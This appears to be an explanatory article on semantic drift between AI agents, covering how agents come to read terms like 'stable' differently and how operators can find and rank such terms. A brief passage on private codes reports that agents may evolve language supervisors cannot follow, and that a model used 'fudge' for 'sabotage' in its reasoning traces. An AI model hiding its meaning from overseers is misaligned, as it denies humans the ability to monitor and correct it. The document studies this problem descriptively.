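# Semantic drift between AI agents: how shared terms come to be read differently, and how to find and repair it

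## What it means for two agents to use one word differently

Organisations have begun to divide work among several AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and send one another messages. Most of these messages are in ordinary human language. Semantic drift commonly means that agents in such a system have come to apply the same word to different things, so that one agent writes a word and another acts on a different meaning.

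*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a Gradient Institute report, gives an example set during a large power outage in a city. A grid agent monitors the network, and a communications agent writes safety notices for residents. The grid agent brings a critical substation under control and sends the message "Substation 7 is now stable." It was trained in engineering, where "stable" means that the substation is running within acceptable limits and no longer risks a cascading failure. The substation is still fragile and cannot take a full load. The communications agent learned from public relations material and crisis templates, where "stable" amounts to "fixed", so it tells residents that power is back and that they may use it normally. Thousands of them switch on their appliances at once, and the surge causes a second,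 worse blackout.

Reid and colleagues invented this example. It shows how a misread word could do harm, but it is not evidence that this has happened or of how often agents misread each other.

### Where an agent's use of a word comes from

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from a large body of text, to predict the next word. It becomes an agent when a developer adds software that gives it instructions, a memory, tools such as a database or an email account, and a channel for messages. A handoff is a message in which one agent (the sender) passes work, a result or a status to another (the receiver). The line about Substation 7 is a handoff that passes on a status. A log is the running record of messages, tool calls and results. After a failure, it is often an operator's main evidence of what happened.

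A model learns how to use a word from the text around that word in its corpus, the body of text on which it trained. In maintenance reports, "stable" tends to appear near voltages, load limits and warnings about what the equipment cannot yet do, while in press releases it tends to appear near apologies and thanks for everyone's patience. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, usually specialised corpus, shifts the model's use of a word towards the use in that corpus. Instructions, earlier messages and retrieved documents also affect what the model writes during a task, so an agent whose instructions are full of announcement templates will tend to use "stable" as it is used in announcements.

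Agents within a single organisation often run on the same underlying model, as Reid and colleagues point out, which gives them a common starting point for how they use words. But Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* that fine-tuning, different instructions and separate updates can each still shift how an agent applies a term. They fine-tuned two copies of one small model on content moderation examples whose labels differed, and the copies contradicted each other in 5.3% of comparisons across six terms such as "harmful" and "spam". Because they chose the training examples to make the copies diverge, the experiment confirms that fine-tuning can cause such a shift but gives little indication of how large the effect is in ordinary systems.

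Systems that mix models have more room for disagreement. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, note that developers increasingly combine agents trained on distinct corpora or drawn from different organisations. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes the validation of a real multi-agent analytics platform in which nothing kept the agents on the same version of their domain definitions. One agent could work from version 1 of the list of stations and another from version 2. This could cause a mismatch, but the paper does not trace any accident to it.

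### Telling a mismatch by what agents do

Schoenegger and colleagues define a term's meaning for an agent by the agent's verdicts: which cases it says the term applies to, which it says the term does not apply to, and which it leaves undecided. They take this approach from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. For practical purposes, there is no need to answer the hard question of what a word "means" to a language model. Two agents have a term mismatch when they use the same term but sort the same cases differently.

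The table classifies five possible states of a substation under each of the two readings in the power-outage example. The states and verdicts are illustrative, and nobody has tested them with real agents.

| State of the substation | Grid agent: is it "stable"? | Communications agent: is it "stable"? |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down, with no customers supplied | No | No |
| Supplying a few streets, and could still set off a cascading failure | No | No |
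| Out of danger and within technical limits, but too fragile for a full load | Yes | No |
| Out of danger and carrying its full load | Yes | Yes |
| Supplying every customer, but one more fault could set off a cascading failure | No | Yes |

The agents agree on three of the five states. An operator who checked them only against a dead substation and a fully working one would find no difference. The agents disagree about the fragile substation and the one that supplies everybody while still in danger, and each agent is the stricter one in one of those two cases.

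The table also shows how the misreading happens. The grid agent writes "stable" when the substation is in the fragile state. The communications agent does not see the substation and has only the word to go on. It takes "stable" to mean one of the two states in which every customer has power, and the fragile state is not one of them. Given that reading, it is reasonable for the communications agent to announce that power is back.

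*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general version of this argument. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment. It treats writing a message as a function *f* that turns a model's internal state *h* into words, *l = f(h)*. Many different internal states can produce the same words, so *f* has no true inverse, and a receiver that tries to recover *h* from *l* will almost always get something else. But this argument applies to every message in human language, including the great majority that cause no trouble. Some of what a sender leaves out doesn't affect what the receiver does next. A definition by verdicts picks out the differences that matter, because a different verdict on the fragile substation leads to a different announcement.

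Another advantage of verdicts is that an outsider can check them without looking inside either model. Asking each agent for a definition is a weaker check, because both might define "stable" as "operating within normal limits" and still disagree about the fragile substation if they use "normal" differently.

A single conflicting answer does not establish a mismatch. Model output is partly random, so the same agent may judge the same case differently on two occasions. Establishing a mismatch requires a pattern of conflicting answers over repeated trials and enough cases, which formal tests of a term are designed to measure.

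### Four things that people call semantic drift

Writers on multi-agent systems use "semantic drift" for several different problems. They can look alike from outside, and they need different repairs.

**Two agents can differ over a word from their first message.** In the substation example, the agents would have disagreed about "stable" on the day they were connected, so the meaning didn't drift. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of 18 protocols for communication between agents, gives "non-performing loan" as another term that two agents might apply differently to the same facts.

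**A change in one agent's use over time.** The agents start out in agreement, but one begins to sort cases differently after an update, further fine-tuning, new instructions or simply a long series of tasks. This is drift in the strict sense. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses the term for changes that build up over many interactions, and projects that such drift would affect nearly half of agents by 600 interactions. The projection comes from 847 simulated workflows and depends on how the simulation was built, so it can't be taken as a rate for deployed systems.

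**Loss of content in relay.** A message can lose detail each time an agent passes it on. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models translate a text back and forth between languages and found that longer chains generally distorted it more. Huang and colleagues call this kind of distortion "semantic drift in sequential handoffs" in simulated pipelines where each agent sees only what the previous one wrote. Suppose the grid agent had written "stable, but not ready for full load" and an agent in between had shortened this to "stable". Residents would have received the same wrong announcement, even if every agent applied the word in the same way. An investigator can tell relay loss from a mismatch by comparing the successive messages to see whether the text changed on the way, since in a mismatch the receiver may have had every word the sender wrote.

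**Private codes.** Reid and colleagues warn that agents which communicate only with each other may adapt their language to save bandwidth or gain influence, until human supervisors can no longer follow it. The agents may then agree on what a word means while the human reader misunderstands it. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a related finding about a single model, OpenAI's o3, which consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its reasoning traces (the text it writes while working towards an answer).

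The subject here is term mismatch, whether it exists from the first message or results from a later change in one agent. Relay loss and private codes are discussed where they are easy to confuse with it.

Confusion over which object a message refers to is a related but separate problem. If one agent says "Substation 7" and the other looks up the wrong record, they may act on different facts even though they agree on what "stable" covers. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this referential drift in *AgentAsk*. Their annotators reviewed 824 execution logs from multi-agent systems and classed 27.3% of the errors at handoffs as referential drift, typically involving pronouns, variable names and record keys. The platform in *The Semantic Training Gap* had a related weakness because its tools accepted free text, so "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" and "North Machining Area" could all refer to one place. Fixed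 identifiers prevent much of this confusion, but they don't help when agents read "stable" differently, because both agents already use the same word and the same substation number.

### Why nothing looks wrong at the time

A misread term usually passes the checks that catch other faults, including checks on the message itself. "Substation 7 is now stable" is well formed, whether it is sent as a sentence or as an entry in a structured status field. The protocols in *Beyond Message Passing* deliver messages and fix their format well, but most of them leave the models at either end to interpret the content. One exception is LMOS, which lets agents tie descriptions of their capabilities to shared vocabularies. The error codes that agent protocols commonly borrow from the web can report that a service is down or a resource is missing, but none reports that a receiver took "stable" to mean "fixed".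 The receiver could hardly send such a code, since it would first have to detect its own misreading.

Nor does the receiver have much cause to query the message. A blank field or a garbled sentence at least leaves a visible gap. A familiar word in a sensible sentence leaves none, and the communications agent has everything it needs to draft an announcement. Reid and colleagues observe that an agent can misinterpret a message while believing that it understood, in which case the conversation log may show no sign of trouble, and they suggest looking beyond the messages for the cause. ("Believing" is shorthand here. All it need mean is that the agent goes ahead without asking a question or recording any doubt.)

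Then both agents report success, and each is right by its own measure. The grid agent had to bring the substation under control and say so, and the communications agent had to inform the public promptly. For this reason, *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how agents fail together in company workflows, records separately whether the task was finished and whether the rule the agents were jointly supposed to uphold still held at the end. In its main example, several customer service agents each grant a credit within their own limit, but the credits together exceed the company's cap. The customer still gets an answer, and the task counts as complete. No agent in that example misreads a word, but when agents do read a term differently, an operator can likewise learn very little from completed tasks about whether they were working to one policy.

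The error therefore comes to light in some later action, often far removed from the message that caused it. In the power-outage example, it appears as a surge in demand. An engineer investigating the second blackout would trace it to an overloaded substation, then to the announcement, and finally to a status message that was accurate in the sense the grid agent intended. The grid agent could have checked the claim that power was fully restored against the grid data if it had received the draft announcement before publication, but the example has no such step, so the public discovers the error first.

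How long a mismatch stays hidden depends partly on its direction. Schoenegger and colleagues imagine a policy agent that tells an execution agent to "flag high-risk cases", where the two agents define "high-risk" differently. If the execution agent's definition is too broad, routine cases pile up for review, which gives the reviewer a reason to ask what is going on. If its definition is too narrow, the missed cases never reach a reviewer, and nothing seems wrong until one of them turns into a breach.

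## Finding the terms most likely to be misread

An operator can't test every word that agents send one another, so the operator starts by guessing which ones to test. A good guess depends on knowing what makes two agents read a word differently. Possible causes are the corpus a model first trained on, later fine-tuning, the agent's instructions, the documents and definitions it looks up, and updates to the model. The evidence for these causes is uneven, and thin for instructions and updates, which are the easiest to change in a running system.

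### What pulls two readings apart

A model learns most of its vocabulary in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. If differences between pretraining corpora mattered a great deal, models from different companies should disagree about ordinary vague words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models from six companies to rate eleven expressions of likelihood from 0 to 100, ten times each. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and they hardly differed over "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They disagreed most about "possible", which they rated about 51 on average, compared with about 37 for people in an older summary of 20 studies.

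When also asked for a reason, most models became more consistent with themselves but differed more from one another. An agent that reasons about a word before acting on it may therefore settle firmly on a reading that its partner doesn't share. The models differ in size and later training as well as in corpus, so pretraining can't explain every gap. The study also presented each word without context, unlike the words in a handoff.

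Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied the words models choose to express uncertainty when they write. They compiled human values for 115 expressions of uncertainty and had models attach such expressions to their answers to mathematical, scientific and medical questions. For each model, they then found the values that best predicted, from the expression alone, whether the answer was right. These values differed substantially from the human ones. For example, models often used "possible" with much less uncertainty than people do, which fits the high figure that Petridis and colleagues found. But values fitted this way depend both on what a model means by "very likely" and on how well it judges its own work.

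The most direct evidence concerns fine-tuning. In the content moderation experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, which used only 150 training examples per copy, the effect varied by term. The two copies never contradicted each other on "benign" and did so in only 2% of cases on "sensitive", but the other four terms failed the researchers' test for agreement. Words used as labels in an agent's fine-tuning examples are therefore worth checking. Further training can also bring readings closer together. *VAQUUM* (2025) compared how people and models that take both images and text judged the fit between a picture and statements such as "There are many horses". Models with extra training in following instructions generally matched people better, though the match depended on how the researchers posed the question.

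Schoenegger and colleagues name different instructions as another cause, but they did not test it. The nearest evidence concerns other text that a model sees during a task. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested how Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, turns vague words of degree into numeric actions. The model distinguished weak words from strong ones, but was less consistent with finer differences. Once it could see the current settings, those settings affected the result more than the choice of word. The study covers one model in one domain, with no human comparison yet. If the result holds more widely, two agents that see different information about the same equipment could respond quite differently to "reduce the load slightly".

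Retrieved documents probably have a similar effect. Petridis and colleagues report that Belem and colleagues (2024) found that a model reads an expression such as "likely" as a higher probability when it accompanies a statement the model already rates as true. People show the same bias, but much more weakly. Documents that change which statements an agent rates as true could therefore change how it reads expressions of likelihood attached to those statements, though this is an inference that Belem and colleagues did not test.

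The cause of a misreading is easier to see when agents look up definitions in a database. If they look up different versions, as the analytics platform in *The Semantic Training Gap* allowed, they can disagree even when each follows its own version faithfully. An operator can find these cases without an experiment by comparing the two definition files line by line.

Evidence on whether model updates change how terms are read is mostly indirect. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drew the boundaries of terms differently under matching prompts, but they took no measurements themselves. Petridis and colleagues gave a model a number, asked it for a matching word, and then asked the same model in a fresh query what number that word stands for. The average error was between 4 and 8 points for every full-size release from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, 9 points for GPT-5.4 mini, and 27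 for GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version. These figures measure each model's consistency with itself, not consistency between releases. They do suggest that there is more reason to suspect misreadings after moving an agent to a smaller, cheaper model than after moving it to the next release of the same size.

### What shared training data changes

A good objection to all this is that agents should mostly use words alike because their training has so much in common. Agents in one organisation usually share a base model because, as Reid and colleagues explain, differentiating them takes resources and gives up the benefits of standardisation. Even models from different companies share much of their training text, which comes largely from public collections of web pages such as Common Crawl, and they go through similar later training. Petridis and colleagues found broad agreement over eleven expressions,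 which is what one would expect if the objection is right.

The objection weakens the claim that different corpora are the main cause of mismatches, at least where "corpus" means pretraining text. A grid agent and a communications agent built on the same model were pretrained on the same engineering reports and press releases. Any difference in how they read "stable" must therefore come from text added later, such as fine-tuning examples, instructions, retrieved documents or the day's messages. None of the studies above compares these causes directly, so ranking them is a matter of judgement. When agents share a base model, the added text is the first place to look. When they run on different models, pretraining remains a possible cause, but the cross-model results suggest that it matters more for a few loosely defined words than for vocabulary in general.

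Sharing a model doesn't guarantee agreement either, even though it rules out differences in corpus. The number-to-word-to-number test resembles a handoff between two agents on the same model, where one picks a word for a number and the other turns the word back into a number. With GPT-5.5, the final number was off by about 4.5 points on average. With GPT-5.4 nano, the average error was more than 25 points, which is what a model would get by ignoring the word and always answering 50.

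Shared training also brings shared errors. Reid and colleagues give a constructed example in which five fraud-detection agents, all fine-tuned from one base model, overlook the same phrasing in a new scam, and the system treats their agreement as grounds for confidence. Agents can share a misreading of a word in the same way. The models that Petridis and colleagues tested assigned higher probabilities to "unlikely" and "improbable" than people do. Two agents could pass "a second outage is unlikely" between them without contradiction, and the duty manager who read it would still infer a smaller chance than they did. Because the agents agree with each other, finding this mismatch takes an outside reference, such as a written definition or the judgement of the people who will act on the word.

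### Kinds of term to look for

Some words are easily misread whichever agents use them. The table sorts these words into six kinds and can be used as a checklist. It doesn't rank them, because it is based on examples rather than counts of failures.

| Kind of term | Example | Two possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Status words | "complete" | The last step has run, or somebody has checked the result |
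| Threshold words | "high-risk" | Any case that raises a concern, or only severe cases |
| Technical words with an everyday sense | "significant" | Unlikely to be due to chance, or large enough to matter |
| Abbreviations | "PR" | A proposed change to software, or public relations |
| Units and time references | "by end of day" | The sender's working day, or midnight where the receiver's customers live |
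| Words for likelihood | "possible" | It could happen, or it is about as likely as not |

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms from vague ones, which helps in deciding what to do about each. An ambiguous term has several meanings, and the reader has to pick one. A vague term has one meaning with unclear limits, so the reader has to decide whether a particular case falls within it. "PR" is ambiguous and "high-risk" is mainly vague. "Harmful" is both, because it may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and each of those has borderline cases. An operator can usually settle an ambiguity by naming the intended sense. Vagueness needs a boundary, such as a score above which a case counts as high-risk, which is harder to agree on because somebody has to decide where it lies.

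The surrounding text often resolves an ambiguous term. A model that reads "cc the finance team" will probably take "cc" to mean copying the team on an email. But two agents can read the same term differently when the text around each one favors a different meaning. A coding agent that has been working on software changes has good reason to take "the PR is ready" to mean a pull request, while a communications agent has just as much reason to expect a press statement.

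Vague words tend to cause more trouble between agents, because both readers start from the right meaning and nothing in the message looks odd. Status words are especially prone to this, since they indicate that a process has passed some point but seldom which one. With units and times, the writer usually has an exact value in mind but leaves part of it out. An omission of this kind led to the unit mismatch that destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999.

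A list of single words would miss some differences in meaning, so phrases need their own entries. Schoenegger and colleagues note that two agents may agree on "high" and on "risk" and still differ over "high-risk".

### Ranking terms by comparing corpora

The checklist identifies terms by type. A second method looks for words that two bodies of text use differently, and it can find terms that nobody thought to suspect. It comes from software engineering, where analysts interview doctors or engineers about a new system and often use the same words as them with different meanings. *Identification of Cross-Domain Ambiguity with Language Models* (Ferrari, Esuli and Gnesi, 2018) proposed comparing texts from each field before the interview to list the terms likely to be misunderstood. *An NLP Approach for Cross-domain Ambiguity Detection in Requirements Engineering* (Ferrari and Esuli, 2019) refined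 and tested the method. *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues, 2021) developed a simpler version for comparing groups of writers, such as younger and older Twitter users.

Both versions rely on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent a word. A small neural network learns these vectors by predicting which words appear near each word, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

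1. **Collect a corpus for each agent's field.** Ferrari and Esuli used up to 10,000 Wikipedia pages per field, or roughly four to six million words. For agents, the fine-tuning text and the document collections they search are better material.
2. **Choose the terms to compare.** A term must be common in one corpus and reasonably common in the other. Ferrari and Esuli required it to appear in a second field at least 30% as often as in the first. They also dropped very common words such as "the" and merged forms such as "requirement" and "requirements".
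3. **Train a separate set of word vectors on each corpus.** A phrase such as "high-risk" needs joining into a single unit first, or the program will treat it as two words.
4. **List each term's nearest neighbours in each corpus.** These are the words whose vectors are most similar to the term's own.
5. **Score the overlap and rank the terms.** The fewer neighbours a term has in common across the two corpora, the higher it goes on the list.
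6. **Read the neighbours of the top terms.** A person has to decide whether the difference matters.

Gonen and colleagues write the score as *score(w) = −|N₁(w) ∩ N₂(w)|*, where *N₁(w)* and *N₂(w)* are the sets of neighbours of word *w* in the two corpora. The score is the number of neighbours the two sets share, made negative so that words with little overlap rank highest.

Suppose that an operator compares grid maintenance reports with public announcements, and takes ten neighbours of "stable" from each. The lists below are invented.

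| Corpus | Ten nearest neighbours of "stable" |
|---|---|
| Maintenance reports | damped, steady, voltage, frequency, balanced, synchronised, marginal, **normal**, secured, islanded |
| Public announcements | restored, resolved, **steady**, safe, **normal**, fixed, operational, complete, reassuring, recovered |

Only "steady" and "normal" appear in both lists, so "stable" scores −2. The score means little by itself, but it can be compared with the scores of other terms. If "outage" shares seven of its ten neighbours, it scores −7 and ranks well below "stable". Splitting one corpus in half at random and scoring the same terms across the halves also gives an idea of how much the lists differ by chance. The neighbours then suggest how the meanings differ. In the reports, the neighbours of "stable" relate to the technical condition of a network, while in the announcements they relate to the end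 of a problem.

Ferrari and Esuli's score also reflects how close each neighbour is to the term. Each word on either list adds the variance of its similarity to the term in the two corpora, divided by its best position on the lists. If "damped" comes first in the reports with a similarity of 0.80 and is missing from the announcements, where it counts as 0, the variance is 0.16, and dividing by position 1 leaves 0.16. "Steady", with similarities of 0.70 and 0.60 and a best position of 2, adds about 0.001. A word in tenth place with a similarity of 0.60 in one corpus and 0 in the other adds 0.009. Close neighbours that appear in only one corpus therefore dominate the score.

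Ten neighbours are enough to explain the method, but applying it requires more. Gonen and colleagues use 1,000 and found that the rankings became substantially more stable from around 250 neighbours. They also leave out words that occur fewer than 200 times in either corpus.

### How well the rankings match human judgement

Ferrari and Esuli tested their method on seven invented projects spanning five fields, including a surgical robot and a social network for athletes. For each project, they took the ten highest-ranked terms and ten others at random. Two annotators read sentences from the different fields and rated how much each term's meaning changed. Accuracy was the share of pairs, each with one high-ranked and one low-ranked term, in which the annotators also found the high-ranked term more ambiguous. Guessing would score 50%. The best result was 88%, but the method did badly in several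 projects. The annotators also agreed poorly with each other, so unreliable ratings may explain some of the low scores.

Gonen and colleagues compared their rankings with human ratings of German words. For 21 words whose meanings differ between general and specialist text, the rank correlation was 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. For 19 words whose meanings had changed over time, it was 0.59. Agents in different fields are closer to the specialist case, which is encouraging, but 21 words is a very small sample.

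The main alternative at the time was to align the two sets of vectors. Separate training runs produce vectors with unrelated axes, so the numbers for "stable" aren't directly comparable. Alignment rotates one set until most words lie close to their counterparts in the other, and words that remain far apart are suspected of being used differently. Gonen and colleagues object that the rotation is fitted to every word, including those whose use has changed. They also found that alignment's results varied more between runs than those of their own method. But alignment did better on the German words that had changed over time, with a correlation of 0.81.

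Jain, Malhotra and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Ambiguity Detection using Linear Transformation of Word Embedding Spaces*, preferred alignment and reported that comparing neighbours gave proper names absurdly high scores. In one project, the neighbour method of Ferrari and colleagues ranked "michael" fourth of 986 terms, while alignment ranked it near the bottom. Gonen and colleagues report the opposite problem, that alignment put many names at the top of the list. They credit the robustness of their method to the large number of neighbours it compares, so Ferrari and Esuli's lists of 100 neighbours may have been too short. Filtering out names is worthwhile with either method. Jain and colleagues did not measure their rankings against human ratings, but "stable" ranked third of 569 terms across computing and sport, which fits the running example.

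Later work used models such as BERT, which produce a separate vector for each occurrence of a word. A single vector for "record" blends its uses in music and athletics, whereas separate vectors let researchers group the occurrences by sense. Gonen and colleagues expected their comparison of neighbours to work with these vectors too, but left that for others to try. Petridis and colleagues took a more direct approach and asked language models how they interpret the word.

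### What a comparison of corpora misses

How an agent reads a term depends on more than its training text, so comparing corpora can miss differences between agents. This matters most for agents that differ only in their instructions. If one model plays both the grid agent and the communications agent, they share a training corpus, and a prompt of a few hundred words is far too short to yield reliable vectors. Old messages can be used as a corpus instead, but Gonen and colleagues' smallest collection held 42 million words, and few systems will have nearly that many.

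Toews and Holland, whose method Jain and colleagues describe, work with less text. They start from ready-made general word vectors and collect every sentence that contains the term in each set of text. They then average the vectors of all the words in those sentences, giving rarer words more weight, and compare the two averages. An operator could apply the same calculation to two agents' messages. But with only a few dozen sentences per term, one unusual incident could shift the average a good deal.

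Agents can also make the same decisions about a term that has different neighbours in each corpus. Ferrari and Esuli found that general words such as "consequence" could rank as ambiguous because they appeared among different topics, although their meaning was the same in every field. "Outage" might appear near engineering terms in one corpus and near apologies in the other, while both agents apply it to exactly the same events.

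The reverse error, in which a term's neighbours match but its meaning differs, is more dangerous. Two banks' manuals might discuss "high-risk" customers in nearly the same words, but one sets the limit at a score of 70 and the other at 90. The term's neighbours would match almost perfectly, yet the banks' agents would disagree about every customer in between. Word vectors are therefore poor at finding terms whose boundary depends on a number. Jain and colleagues describe another kind of difference that word vectors can miss. Artificial intelligence borrowed a whole group of words from biology, including "neural" and "genetic", so a word can keep its neighbours while the entire group means something else.

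So a low score is no reason to clear a term the checklist has flagged. The comparison is most useful for adding terms to the list.

### Drawing up the short list

The list should start with the words that change the receiver's next action, which an operator can mark by going through the handoffs. The operator can then add the suspect terms from the checklist and any unexpected ones from the corpus comparison. Words that never affect an action can be left off, even if two agents use them very differently.

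Each term then needs a rough estimate of how likely a misreading is and how much harm it would do. The harm depends on whether the receiver acts without review, whether anyone can undo the action, and how long it would take someone to notice the error. When the two estimates rank terms differently, harm should usually take priority, because the evidence on likelihood is weak, while an operator generally knows what happens when an agent publishes a notice or switches on a power line. The table gives an invented list for the power-outage system, with a repair agent added.

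| Order | Term and handoff | Likelihood of a misreading | Cost of a misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "complete", from repair agent to grid agent | Medium: the work may be finished but not tested | Very high: the grid agent could put power through an unsafe line |
| 2 | "stable", from grid agent to communications agent | High: a status word with few shared neighbours | High: a surge in demand could cause a second blackout |
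| 3 | "unlikely", from grid agent to communications agent | Medium: models tend to rate it higher than people do | Medium to high: a hospital might not prepare its backup supply |
| 4 | "priority customer", from communications agent to repair agent | Medium: it may mean a hospital or a large account | Medium: crews could make repairs in the wrong order |
| 5 | "back by 6", from repair agent to communications agent | High: it could mean morning or evening | Low: a correction is quick and cheap |

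"Complete" ranks first even though "stable" is more likely to be misread, because an unsafe line could kill someone. "Back by 6" ranks last but is the easiest to fix, since the repair agent only has to write "18:00". Writing out abbreviations, units and times this way leaves more effort for status and threshold words, which need a test in which both agents judge the same cases.

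## Why agents that rarely interact lack stable conventions

People who work together soon learn what their colleagues mean by words like "stable" and "complete", usually without discussing a definition. Experiments with people suggest that this learning depends on meeting the same partner repeatedly, remembering earlier exchanges and finding out whether the partner understood. A handoff between agents may offer none of these, so an operator may not be able to rely on agents to settle much of the short list themselves.

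### How two people settle on a name

Psychologists study this learning with repeated reference games, in which one person describes the same set of objects several times so that another can pick them out. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, used twelve tangrams, ambiguous figures built from simple geometric shapes. One person had to get a partner to arrange the figures in a particular order. They could talk as much as they liked but couldn't see each other's arrangements, and they did the task six times with the same figures.

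Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that partners settle on a name together. The speaker proposes a description. The listener accepts it, often just by letting the conversation move on, or the two of them repair or replace it until both are satisfied. The descriptions quickly get shorter. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a figure first called "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand", which becomes "martini" after three to six repetitions.

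Brennan and Clark (1996) called the result a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two particular partners on what to call something. Hawkins and colleagues describe one of Brennan and Clark's experiments, in which people called a shoe "the shoe" while it was the only one in view, then switched to a more exact name such as "the pennyloafer" when other shoes appeared beside it. Many speakers kept the longer name after the other shoes were gone, although they no longer needed it.

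A convention is a way of using a term that a whole group follows and expects others to follow, so a pact between two people is not yet a convention. (Many researchers use "convention" for both.) Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark showed the difference in 1992 by replacing the listener after six rounds. The speakers went back to long descriptions instead of trying "martini" on the newcomer, and the new pairs then worked out new short names together. Misunderstandings stayed rare, at about 2.3%. The grid agent in the power-outage example did the opposite when it sent an engineer's short word to a reader who had never worked with engineers.

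### How a pact becomes a convention

If people start afresh with every partner, something else has to explain why a customer can order an "espresso" from a stranger. Hawkins and colleagues explain it with a hierarchical Bayesian model. "Bayesian" means that a person holds expectations in the form of probabilities and adjusts them as evidence comes in. "Hierarchical" means that these expectations have two levels, one for what this partner means by a word and one for what people in general mean by it. The update rule is:

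*P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)*

Here *φₖ* is the set of meanings that partner *k* uses, *Θ* describes how meanings vary across the community, and *Dₖ* is the record of exchanges with that partner. The right-hand side multiplies how well those meanings explain what the partner has said and done, how usual they would be in the community, and what the person believed about the community beforehand. The sign *∝* means "proportional to".

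Under this rule, an exchange with one partner changes a person's expectations about that partner a lot and about everyone else only slightly. When several partners use a word the same way, the person's expectations about the whole community shift too, and the person becomes willing to try the word with a stranger.

Hawkins and colleagues tested this on 92 people in groups of four. Each person played 16 rounds with each of the other three members in turn. Descriptions got shorter within each pairing and longer again when the partner changed, so people were taking account of who they were talking to. But the opening description also got shorter from one partner to the next, so people were carrying something over from earlier pairings. People who were not currently paired also came to use more of the same words.

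The model also explains why first descriptions are long. Suppose a speaker has two words available, each with a 55% chance of pointing the listener to the right object. Either word alone would mislead the listener 45% of the time. If the speaker uses both, both mislead about 20% of the time (0.45²). About half the time the words conflict and the listener learns nothing, which does less harm than a false belief. Once the listener has chosen correctly a few times, the speaker can safely drop one word.

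Stable conventions depend on feedback. If the speaker can't find out how the listener understood a word, and the listener can't find out what the speaker meant, both keep the expectations they started with. Hawkins and colleagues cite an experiment by Hupet and Chantraine (1992) in which people repeatedly described the same objects for an imaginary partner who would see the descriptions later. The descriptions did not get shorter, and some got longer.

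### A worked example

The following example is invented and much simpler than the full model, with only one sender, one receiver and one term.

Suppose that the communications agent has two possible readings of "stable". Reading A is "every customer has power", and reading B is "within technical limits, but perhaps too fragile for a full load". Its training gives A a weight of 8 and B a weight of 2, as though it had already seen eight uses of the word in sense A and two in sense B. It therefore expects B with a probability of 2/10. Each clear use of B adds 1 to the weight of B, where a clear use is one that leaves no doubt that the sender meant B. The grid agent might add, for instance, that residents should keep their heating off. After *n* clear uses, the probability is:

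*P(B) = (2 + n) / (10 + n)*

| Clear uses of B | Calculation | Probability that the receiver expects B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/10 | 20% |
| 3 | 5/13 | 38% |
| 6 | 8/16 | 50% |
| 7 | 9/17 | 53% |
| 20 | 22/30 | 73% |
| 70 | 72/80 | 90% |

The receiver needs seven clear uses before it favours B, and 70 before it expects B nine times out of ten. If a clear use comes up once a month, the receiver takes seven months to favour B and nearly six years to reach 90%.

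Many agents start each session with no record of earlier ones. If the communications agent sees three clear uses in a session, its estimate for B rises from 20% to 38%, then returns to 20% at the start of the next session. It will favour B only if a single session contains seven clear uses, however long the two agents work together. The operator would have to store the agreed meaning somewhere that the agent reads every session.

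Fading memory can have the same effect as wiped memory. Hawkins and colleagues give older exchanges less weight, partly because a partner's usage may change. In several of their simulations, each exchange has 0.8 times the weight of the one after it. With that discount in the worked example, the total weight of clear uses can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, however many there are. The probability of B then levels off at 7/15, or 47%, so A always remains more likely.

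Sending more messages helps only if they fit one reading and not the other. "Substation 7 is now stable" fits both, so even a thousand messages like it would add nothing to *n*. Such messages could even do harm. If the communications agent saves its own announcements and later finds "stable" next to "power is back", its notes will look like further evidence for A.

The example covers only learning from use, but a model can also follow a definition the first time it reads one. Nobody has shown that language models update their expectations by this formula.

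### Can copies of one model do it?

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had people and OpenAI's GPT-5 play the tangram game in pairs. Each pair consisted of two people, two copies of GPT-5, or a person and GPT-5. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was a person or GPT-5. Partners took turns describing figures over 50 rounds, and each of the ten figures came up five times. After every round, both partners saw which figure the speaker had meant and which the listener had chosen.

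| Pair | Correct choices, start to end | Words per description, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | Down to about 30 |

The copies of GPT-5 did not understand each other especially well at first, so sharing a model was not enough. But they reached 86% the second time through the figures. Their wording also became steadier, and by the end their successive descriptions of a figure overlapped about twice as much as those of human pairs. They hardly shortened their messages, which makes sense because extra words take a model no effort.

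Pairs of a person and GPT-5 improved much less, perhaps partly because the partners described the figures in different ways. In human pairs, 68% of the descriptions compared a figure to something, such as an ice skater. Between copies of GPT-5, 5% did, and the rest listed shapes or mixed the two approaches. When its partner was another copy, GPT-5 also tended to stay closer to a description that had just worked than to one that had failed, but it did not do this reliably with a human listener.

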